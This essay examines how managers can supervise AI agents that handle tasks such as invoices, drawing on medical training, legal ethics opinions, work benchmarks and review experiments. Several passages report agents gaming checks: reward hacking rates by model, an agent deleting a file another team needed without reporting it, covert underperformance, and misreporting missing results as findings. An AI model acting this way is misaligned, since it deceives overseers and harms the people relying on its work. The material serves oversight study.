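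The trial does not show that supervision has no effect. A senior doctor reviewed every new patient in both arrangements, so the trial compared a good deal of checking with even more. It was also too small to rule out a useful effect. If we treat the two confidence intervals as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in errors of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 10 per cent. The physician Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place at a single hospital whose training programme emphasised residents' autonomy, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

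In the trial, every attending who responded rated the quality of care favourably after joining the rounds, compared with 80 per cent after staying away, but the error counts did not clearly show that joining improved care. A finance manager who believes that reading every memo has improved the payments may be similarly mistaken, and would need to count errors to find out.

Closer supervision also had a drawback. When the attending was on rounds, first-year trainees spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64, and fewer of them felt efficient or autonomous. This would not arise with an agent, because an agent will not hold back information when a senior person is reading.

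Supervision may not bring a beginner's work up to the supervisor's standard. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a study of past operations at one hospital, found medication errors in about 0.1 per cent of cases. The risk was markedly higher when supervised trainees gave the anaesthetic than when attending anaesthesiologists did. Differences between the cases may explain part of the gap, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a memo a manager has approved is as good as one the manager wrote.

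### Maturity in a task, and small losses

Business managers have a looser version of the same idea. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, argued in his book *High Output Management* that how closely a manager should monitor a subordinate depends on the subordinate's task-relevant maturity, meaning their "experience with a specific task and his prior performance with it" (quoted in Lighthouse's *The Most Important Management Concept You're Missing*). According to tianpan.co's *Task-Relevant Maturity*, the manager specifies what to do, when and how if maturity is low, reasons through the work with the subordinate if it is medium, and agrees the goals and monitors progress if it is high. Grove also advised managers to delegate the activities they know best because those are easier to monitor, according to a reader's notes on *High output management*.

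Maturity is specific to a task, so even a very experienced person starts with little of it in a new job. In *On Micromanagement* (2010), the investor Ben Horowitz applies this point to senior executives and suggests that a chief executive might review a new head of engineering's first 20 or so decisions. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that writes excellent software but has never seen a particular company's invoices.

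But twenty decisions are not many. Someone who gets one decision in ten wrong still has a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 right in a row. Few managers could ask a new clerk to work through 300 of last year's invoices as a test, but an agent can do it in a short time without paying any of them. An agent that gets one invoice in a hundred wrong has only about a 5 per cent chance of finishing all 300 without a mistake, provided its errors are independent.

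Some mistakes will happen only in real use, and what people learn from them can justify the harm. In *Learning Through Failure*, Sitkin (1992) argued for a "strategy of small losses", saying that an organisation that never fails learns little and that it can learn from modest failures without much harm. Psych Safety, a guide to workplace research, lists his five conditions for a useful failure: it results from a carefully planned action, the outcome was uncertain beforehand, the scale is modest, people respond quickly, and the area is familiar enough for them to learn from what happened.

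A month in which the agent pays only small invoices from known suppliers can meet all five conditions. The manager has to decide beforehand what counts as an error, read the results each day, and change the instructions when something goes wrong. If nobody looks until the end of the month, the same mistake may have occurred 30 times, so the failure is no longer modest in scale and the response is slow. In Sitkin's argument the organisation does the learning, so the agent doesn't have to learn, but someone must have the job of writing down the lessons from each failure.

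### The lawyer's duty to supervise

Lawyers have a professional duty to supervise paralegals and other helpers who are not lawyers. Under Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, on which most US states base their own, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that a helper's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. The lawyer is responsible for misconduct that he or she ordered or knowingly approved, or that he or she learned of in time to avoid or reduce the harm but did not act on. The lawyer must therefore make reasonable arrangements and respond promptly to mistakes, but does not have to prevent every one.

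In July 2024 the association applied these duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, a firm's managers must set clear policies on how staff may use AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that staff follow them. For outside tools, the opinion draws on earlier guidance about outsourcing, such as checking a vendor's credentials and how it protects confidential information. How much a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all after checking the tool's summaries against a smaller sample and finding them accurate.

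That example gives graduated responsibility based on a sample, so the arithmetic for Horowitz's 20 decisions applies to it too. A sample of 20 contracts can rule out a very unreliable tool, but it can easily miss an error that affects one contract in fifty. The sample offers little protection if an affected contract contains the clause that decides a lawsuit.

Opinion 512 is advisory, and state bars have since addressed agents more directly. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (March 2026) describes Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, which covers agents that deal with prospective clients. Oregon also relies on Rule 5.3, but has the lawyer supervise the company that provides the service instead of treating the agent as an "assistant". This seems sensible, since a vendor can answer questions and sign contracts. But the vendor may not know what its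 agent told a particular caller, so a careful lawyer would also read some of the transcripts.

Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI and agents and creates no new obligations, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). California is going further. The state bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* recounts an August 2025 letter in which the state's Supreme Court directed the bar to consider putting its AI guidance into the binding rules and to consider further guidance on agents. The bar's ethics committee acted on the court's letter in May 2026, according to Dent's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026). The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* holds lawyers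 fully responsible for work they produce with AI and states that supervisory controls and verification become more important as a system gains autonomy.

California's proposed rules would extend a lawyer's duty to supervise staff to the staff's use of technology, including AI. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* argues that such rules fundamentally conflict with systems that pursue an objective on their own. Whether they conflict depends on the assignment. If an agent searches case law unwatched for three hours and writes a draft, a lawyer can still read the draft before it has any effect. But if the agent can also file the document with the court, reviewing it later does not satisfy a duty to check it first.

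### What carries over

There is a good case for comparing AI systems with human staff in much of management. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders cite Anthropic's account of building a research system from several cooperating agents. Anthropic got better results by giving each agent a clear objective, an output format, guidance on tools, and boundaries. Schneier and Sanders remark that this reads like a classic manual on delegation, and suggest that the resemblance may exist because developers have shaped AI models with human feedback and examples. Their evidence concerns how to get good work out of agents and bears much less on how to catch bad work.

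Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) offer a more qualified defence in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*. They argue that a manager may need to treat an agent as an intern in an unfamiliar situation and as a service provider in a well-defined one, where the manager sets the result, the limits and the cases the agent must refer back. Treating every agent as an intern can waste a manager's time on work the agent already does reliably. They also warn against trusting a label too much, citing an experiment in which people caught fewer errors in work attributed to an "AI employee".

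Diomidis Spinellis makes a similar argument in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026). He writes that whether the worker is a person or an agent, the manager has to specify the result, grant only the necessary authority, monitor progress, check the output and remain accountable. His example of failure is Barings, a 230-year-old British bank that collapsed in 1995. The trader Nick Leeson effectively controlled both his trades and the office that recorded them, so he could hide his losses. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays a company's invoices should not also be able to edit suppliers' bank details or reconcile the ledger.

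These practices carry over to AI systems because they change the task rather than the worker. Separating payment from bookkeeping protects a company whether the work is done by a dishonest employee, a careless one or software. The same is true of assigning named units of work, limiting authority, starting with a trial on small amounts and making a person answerable for the result. Practices that rely on the worker's memory, motives or judgement need a substitute.

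### What needs a substitute

The comparison fails most clearly when a manager corrects a mistake. If a manager explains to a clerk that a certain supplier quotes prices without tax, the clerk will probably remember next month and may think of asking about other suppliers. Spinellis observes that an agent does not normally retain dependable memories of past work. A correction that the manager types into a single conversation may be gone by the next batch, so someone has to put it into the agent's standing instructions or into a record the agent reads each time. Every copy of the agent can then have the new instruction the same morning, which is faster than people can match.

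Graduated responsibility also assumes that the worker who earned the good record will do the future work, but an agent's model can change. Spinellis warns that a company depending on an outside model is exposed to unannounced changes in the model's behaviour. The company could loosely adapt the lapse period in ten Cate's scheme, treating an agent's permissions as lapsed whenever its model or instructions change. It could restore them after the agent has reprocessed a saved set of old invoices, including those it once got wrong.

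Employees also check their work because they have something to lose. A clerk who pays the wrong company may face an awkward conversation, a missed promotion or dismissal. An agent has no career to protect, so a manager can't rely on that motive. Fear also leads people to conceal mistakes, as Leeson did, but an agent without that fear can still hide a failure by reporting success. The company can only partly replace the missing motive, by imposing consequences on those who can respond to them, such as the employee who owns the process and the vendor under its contract, and by limiting what a careless worker could do.

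A junior's habit of asking for help is harder to replace. In a study that ten Cate and Chen summarise, a clinician praised a trainee because "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks". Agents do sometimes stop to ask, like the expense-filing agent in Anthropic's example, but Spinellis thinks an agent is often unlikely to hesitate, object or notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd. The manager can set conditions that stop the work whether or not the agent has doubts, such as new bank details, an amount that differs from the order, or a supplier's first invoice. Such rules catch only the situations someone thought of, while a clerk might also question a bill from a supplier that closed last year.

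An agent works faster than a junior employee, so its manager needs to check its work sooner. Suppose a clerk who enters 40 invoices a day has misunderstood a tax code. If the manager checks every afternoon, there are at most 40 errors to fix. An agent could make the same mistake on 300 invoices before lunch. Daily or weekly checks suit the pace at which people work, but an agent needs a limit based on quantity, such as a stop after every 25 payments until someone has looked at them.

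Copies of an agent also lack the variety of a human team. If a supplier redesigned its invoice, six clerks would probably not all misread it, and whoever noticed the change would tell the others, but six copies of one agent with the same instructions may well all make the same mistake. Spinellis warns that a small misunderstanding can become thousands of consistent errors. A hospital that promotes one trainee too early puts that trainee's patients at risk, but a company that gives an agent wider permissions gives them to every copy. The company would do better to limit the new permissions to a few suppliers at first.

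An agent's skills are uneven, so the shortcuts people use to judge one another are less reliable when applied to it. A clerk who writes a lucid account of a dispute has probably understood it, and a fourth-year trainee can probably do what third-year trainees do. With an agent, good prose is weak evidence of good judgement. Spinellis notes that managers have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in people, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. Ten Cate and Grove both advise against generalising from one task to another. The same advice applies to agents, but the tasks have to be smaller. Reading an amount, matching it to an order and judging an excuse for late delivery each need a separate test.

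An agent cannot take on legal responsibility. A company can discipline or sue a dishonest clerk, and a bar can suspend a lawyer, but an agent has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. The company's contract with the vendor determines what it can recover from the vendor. Comparing the agent to a supplier, as Oregon's opinion in effect does, fits better here than comparing it to a junior employee. The supplier comparison suggests settling who pays for which mistakes before the work begins.

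Reviewing an agent's work also has less lasting benefit than reviewing a junior's. When a law partner spends an hour correcting an associate's draft, the draft improves and, over the years, the associate becomes a better lawyer who can supervise others. Correcting an agent's draft improves only that draft unless someone turns the corrections into instructions. If companies also hire fewer juniors, they may later lack people who can judge the agents' work. Spinellis compares this to Boeing, which handed so much of its 787 airliner to suppliers that it weakened its own ability to see and fix problems, and the programme ran nearly three years late. A finance department could keep some of its ability to judge agents' work by having its clerks handle a share of the invoices themselves, including some disputed ones.

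## Tests of how often AI work fails, and how badly

A manager who wants an error rate for an agent can start with existing tests. The most useful ones give agents the kind of work companies pay for and have people who know that work grade the results. Scores vary too much between these tests for any one score to be reliable in a cost calculation, but the tests show which kinds of work go wrong and how.

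### Work marked to an employee's standard

Epoch AI tests models on the work of its own staff. Its *how close is ai to taking my job* had proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

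Epoch marks the results by hand against a rubric, a list of points an employee's work would have to meet. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the points on average. In the November round that Hong reports, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. Still, no model met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to.

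An agent can score 82 per cent and still produce usable work far less than 82 per cent of the time. If a task has ten points to meet and the agent has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the points a model meets may be the easy ones. They would have rejected or sent back every October product if an employee had submitted it.

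Some of the faults they describe are easier to notice than others. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was hard to read, which anyone can see at a glance. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Similarly, an agent handling accounts might fail to open a fifth of the delivery notes and report that suppliers are failing to deliver. A manager who read only that report would have no reason to doubt it.

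When doing research in November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's review of its own draft. But Epoch had to remove one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

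Scores on other tests of professional work range from similar to far lower. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. The best success rate on it rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the most capable models to be worth their price, including chip design and quantitative trading.

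| Test | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | The group's own tasks | 82% of rubric points |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Whole freelance projects | 16.1% |
| GDPx, at its launch in November 2026 | Eleven specialised fields | 12% |

The models' ranking also changes from test to test. GPT-6.2 Astra trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capabilities. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but called it bad at software engineering. A company choosing an agent for invoices would learn more from a test close to that job, such as Mercor's separate benchmark for accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, and even more from testing agents on its own files.

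### How bad the failures are

An average score does not distinguish a clumsy paragraph from ruinous advice. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is too old to describe current models, but it contains a method for separating minor failures from serious ones. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from 44 occupations, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did at least as well as the expert in about 39 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

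OpenAI then had experts rate how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it lost. The most common rating was acceptable but subpar. The experts rated about 27 per cent of the losing products bad and about 3 per cent catastrophic, meaning that the work could do serious harm if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of comparisons, its work was catastrophic on just under 2 per cent of all tasks. For a manager setting a damage limit, that 2 per cent matters more than the 61. Users also report severe failures outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 unverified user reports, and an AI classifier rated 3.4 per cent of them as irreversible or critical.

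An AI's answer can lead to a costly mistake even when every statement in it is true, so checking each sentence for errors can miss the problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax benchmark from a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, opens with a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027.

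*GDPval* also estimates the time saved when a person reviews the model's work and redoes whatever is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task alone. GPT-5 took only a few minutes, and reviewing its work took another 109. The work had a 39 per cent chance of being good enough. If the expert does the task whenever it isn't, the expected time is about 361 minutes, which makes the expert roughly 1.1 times as fast as before. Without counting review and rework, GPT-5 looked about 90 times as fast as the expert.

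If we keep the other figures and raise w to 83 per cent, the expert works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the model's work were always good enough, the expert would work only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. If w is below about 28 per cent, the work takes longer with the model than without it. However, the formula assumes that the reviewer recognises all the inadequate work. A reviewer who misses some of it spends less time on repairs, so careless reviewing would look like a productivity gain.

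Human grading is slow, so evaluators have reason to use another model instead. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains one reason for such gaps with a freelance project in which GPT-5.5 supplied a faked 3D image. A judge has to open the project in the design software and inspect the shapes to catch the fake, and current agents are weak at this. An AI grader can therefore miss a fault because it has the same limitation as the AI that did the work.

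### Task length and reliability

METR summarises what an agent can do as a time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, however long the agent runs. METR times people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The curve can be written as

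p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b describes how steeply success falls. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. To go from an even chance to four successes in five, the task had to be about eleven times shorter.

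METR estimates that a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of nearly five hours has an 80 per cent chance on one of only 27 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the second figure would be about 93 minutes. It is probably lower because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for a model, so some short ones fail as well. Cutting a long job into short pieces therefore won't make it reliable unless someone checks the pieces.

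METR's headline figure for the strongest agents is now about a working week. If their 80 per cent horizon is still one-eleventh of that, it is a little under four hours. The same curve would give a 95 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes, but it is least reliable at such extremes, where a few faulty or unusual tasks can shift it a lot. Few finance departments would accept even one error in twenty. These horizons are rough estimates, and rougher still for work that software cannot check.

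### Cheating, and how it might spread

Besides failing at a task, agents sometimes satisfy the measure of success without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

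| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A manager who checked only the amount of free space would have counted the task as done.

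Cheating rates vary enough to affect the choice of model, and the rates for two Gemini 4 models that Google released within a week of each other differ by more than a factor of two. But the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't predict how often a model would cheat in a company's own work. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important ones. That seems a reasonable precaution, and it is a reason not to test a model that cheats often by letting it handle payments, even small ones.

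Measured rates can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses an AI monitor to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Poor work also doesn't always involve a visible trick. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did some work worse without disclosing it.

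Companies often run several agents side by side, and one agent's cheating might influence the others. An agent that reads another agent's accepted memo could treat a shortcut in it as an example to follow.

Calculations that treat agents' errors as independent are too optimistic if agents copy one another's cheating. Suppose ten agents share a batch of invoices and each has a 2 per cent chance of cheating. If they act independently, three or more will cheat in about one batch in a thousand. Now suppose the agents can see one another's accepted work and usually copy any cheating they find. At least one agent will start cheating in about 18 batches out of 100. In the worst case, where the first cheat always comes early enough for the others to copy, most of the ten will cheat in those batches.

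Shared training already makes agents' mistakes overlap, but the manager can do more about imitation than about training. The manager can keep the agents from reading one another's finished memos and have a person check a few memos from each agent early in the batch. If an agent is found cheating, restarting the whole group would be safer than returning only the bad memo, because other agents may already have copied the cheat.

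### A small trial on one's own tasks

For the invoice job, the manager can run a trial based on these tests in a few days. Past invoices are the best material because the company knows how they turned out. Someone must first remove the decisions and later correspondence from the files the agent can read. The manager should draw one set of invoices at random, from as many suppliers as possible, to estimate the ordinary error rate. A second set should contain invoices chosen because they are difficult, such as duplicates, disputed invoices, those with changed bank details, and any forgeries the company has caught. The manager should score the two sets separately, because a combined error rate would not reflect the mix of invoices in a real month.

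Before the agent starts, the manager writes down what counts as an error and sorts errors by consequence, for example into those that waste a few minutes, those that cost money the company can get back, and those that cost money it can't. Clerks can write memos for some of the same invoices, and a colleague can mark all the memos without knowing who or what wrote them. This guards against prejudice for or against the agent and shows how often the clerks are wrong. The colleague should open the original documents, look for omissions as well as false statements, and note the minutes spent on each memo so the manager can work out whether the agent saves time.

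If the first results are poor, the manager will improve the instructions and try again. The second attempt needs new invoices, because the revised instructions may prevent only the mistakes found in the first.

If the agent gets all 30 randomly chosen invoices right, the trial rules out only error rates above about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An agent with that error rate would get all 30 right one time in twenty, since 0.905 to the power of 30 is 0.05. On the company's 400 invoices a month, that rate could still mean 38 wrong memos. For trials without errors, dividing 3 by the number of items gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, which here is 10 per cent.

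| Invoices in the trial | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

These figures assume that the invoices fail independently. Thirty invoices in one supplier's standard format are closer to one trial repeated 30 times than to 30 separate trials. The same is true of 30 runs on one invoice, although a few repeats are worthwhile to see whether the agent gives the same answer each time. A trial of one agent working alone is also weak evidence about a group of agents that share their work.

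A test on thirty invoices is enough to expose an agent that gets one in five wrong, because such an agent would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting all thirty right. Passing that test can justify letting the agent draft memos that a clerk will check. Before letting it schedule payments, a manager would want to test it on several hundred invoices and look especially for errors that would have sent money to the wrong account.

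No affordable trial can rule out rare, very expensive errors. The company handles 4,800 invoices a year, so to show with the same confidence that the agent makes fewer than one such error a year, it would need about 14,400 invoices, or three years' worth, without one. Deliberately including difficult cases such as known forgeries helps a little, because an agent that accepts one has failed, however well it does on average. But an agent that rejects every known forgery may still accept a new kind, so the manager should set the cap on payments according to what the company can afford to lose, even if the trial went well.

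## Experiments on reviewing drafts

A trial on old invoices estimates how often an agent is wrong, but the number of errors that reach a supplier also depends on how many the person who signs the memos catches. Researchers can measure this by planting errors. In two recent experiments, professionals caught well under half of the planted errors, compared with the 60 per cent assumed in the earlier invoice calculations.

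### Managers reviewing budgets and job descriptions

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers review a document differently depending on who they think wrote it. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. About a week later, 857 of them did a review task, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

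Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budget documents. The planted errors included a budget document listing a contract as a way to reduce costs when the attached spreadsheet showed costs rising, and an entry-level job description requiring more than ten years' experience (State of Brand, *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust Faster Than It's Cutting Costs*, 2026).

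Everyone in the same field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied what they said about who had drafted them. They told one group that the managers themselves had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart, and a third that it was Alex, a human employee in the same position.

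On average, managers caught about 41 per cent of the errors, with no detectable difference between labels. Calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool changed that rate by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a change of about 4 points in either direction. But about a quarter of the managers in the tool group could not say afterwards who had written the drafts, so a label that people see every day at work might have more effect.

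Managers caught about the same share of errors in the AI tool's drafts as in Alex's, which suggests that automation bias does not explain the errors they missed. For these documents at least, the problem seems to be checking a finished draft under time pressure, even when the draft has a human author's name on it.

A detection rate of 41 per cent makes review much less valuable. In the earlier batch of 100 invoices, review would save $420 instead of $800. If the company also holds payments for a day, review would save money only if the agent got more than 8.5 per cent of invoices wrong, up from 5.8 per cent. Invoices are simpler than budgets, so a clerk may well catch a larger share of errors than these managers did.

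False alarms add to the work of reviewing. About 30 per cent of the passages the managers marked contained no error, even though the researchers had put errors in every document. Where most drafts are correct, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the marked passages.

### Firms that list AI agents as staff

In the survey, 23 per cent of managers said their organisation lists AI agents on its org charts or workflow charts. Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an imaginary AI employee called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but cannot release a payment until a human manager signs.

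Among managers from organisations with such charts, the label did matter. The right-hand column of the table shows the average for the tool group plus the estimated effect of the label.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer, when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
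| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of a manager's marks that were real errors and R is the share of errors the manager caught. It fell by 16 per cent, and requests for another reviewer rose by 44 per cent.

In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the shift in responsibility with a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their own spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass recounts that a manager whose company has an agent named Kevin told the researchers that colleagues react to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. The person who signed still has to answer for the error.

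The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the average result, because it comes from only about 60 managers per label. Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will find an effect somewhere by chance. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review as outcomes. Its public part does not mention the division by organisation chart, and the full analysis plan is not public.

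Some of the results make chance a less likely explanation for the pattern. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by how often they used AI, by industry and by company size, and none of these divisions produced the same pattern. The increase in requests for another reviewer is large compared with its margin of error. The shift in responsibility is less certain, because its difference from the result for other managers is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

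The descriptions differed in familiarity as well as in label. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, whereas the manager had only recently started using the AI tool, so some managers may have relaxed because they were used to ALEX-3. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers from these organisations did not review his work any worse than the tool's.

Managers in these organisations may also overestimate how carefully they review. In the survey, 66 per cent said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 per cent of managers elsewhere. When told that a tool had written the drafts, they caught 37 per cent of the errors, while managers elsewhere caught 42 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

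### Why the press figure is 18 per cent

Some press accounts give a different number. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by several of the researchers, reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the supposed author was an AI employee. O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) repeats the figure. Both present it as a result for managers in general, although the drop appeared only in organisations that list AI agents on their organisation charts. HRD's report on the July 2026 version of the paper, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still gives about 16 per cent and specifies which managers the figure applies to.

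The two percentages probably measure different things. The 16 per cent is the fall in the combined score, which also reflects false alarms. The share of errors caught fell from 37 to 30 per cent, a drop of about 19 per cent, which is much closer to the press figure. Rounding or a slightly different analysis could account for the remaining one-point difference.

Some summaries also present survey results as experimental findings. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list damage to professional identity and trust among the findings of the randomised experiment. In the March 2026 version of the paper, the evidence on identity and trust consists of correlations in the survey, and the label had no detectable effect on managers' worries about job security. The correlations could have other causes, because companies that call AI a teammate may differ from others in many ways that affect how their staff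 feel.

### When asking for a second reviewer is right

Wiles describes the extra requests for review as managers "kicking it down the road", and O'Donnell says they cancel out the time the AI was supposed to save. But the managers may have had good reason to ask. When nothing was at stake, 98 per cent of managers in the tool group whose organisations had no AI agents on their charts wanted another review. The researchers then gave managers who asked for one three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and took three away if they had caught more than half.

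Managers in organisations that list AI agents caught only 30 to 37 per cent of errors on average, so most of them should have asked. By the paper's measure, the AI-employee label raised their share of correct decisions about whether to ask by roughly 17 percentage points. With the label, these managers checked less well but were more willing to act as if they had missed something.

Suppose a second reviewer finds 40 per cent of the errors the first reviewer missed, and managers are equally likely to ask for help whether they missed many errors or few. With the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37 per cent of errors and half of the managers ask for help, so the two stages together catch about 50 per cent. With the employee label, the first reviewer catches 30 per cent and 72 per cent of managers ask for help, so the total is again about 50 per cent. The employee label therefore leads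 to 44 per cent more second reviews, but the company catches about the same share of errors. It would catch fewer if the second reviewer assumed that the first had already checked everything.

### Doctors reviewing replies to patients

In a similar assignment in medicine, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

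The doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. Between 35 and 45 per cent of them sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. With so few participants, the share of all doctors who would correct all four could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

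At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent each draft unedited, so at least four doctors per draft changed something else and left the error in. A company that counts edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how carefully its reviewers check drafts. The doctors' own impressions were no more reliable, as 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent believed the drafts were safe to use.

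Biro and colleagues suggest that automation bias, workload and the tendency to favour an explanation one already has in mind may all have contributed. Most of the drafts were sound, which may also have made the doctors less careful. The simulation cannot separate these causes, because all 20 doctors worked from AI drafts. A doctor who missed the signs of a blood clot while reviewing a draft might also have missed them when writing the reply without one.

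### Errors in the text and errors outside it

Errors differ a good deal in what a reviewer needs to notice them. The examples from the two experiments fall into three groups, each with a counterpart in the invoice job.

| What exposes the error | Examples from the experiments | In an approval memo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the draft closely | A misspelt medicine; an entry-level job that requires ten years' experience | The figures do not add up to the total |
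| Comparing the draft with the material behind it | A budget that contradicts its spreadsheet; a reply that ignores the patient's symptoms | The amount differs from the order |
| Looking up a fact elsewhere | Outdated vaccination advice | The supplier no longer uses that bank account |

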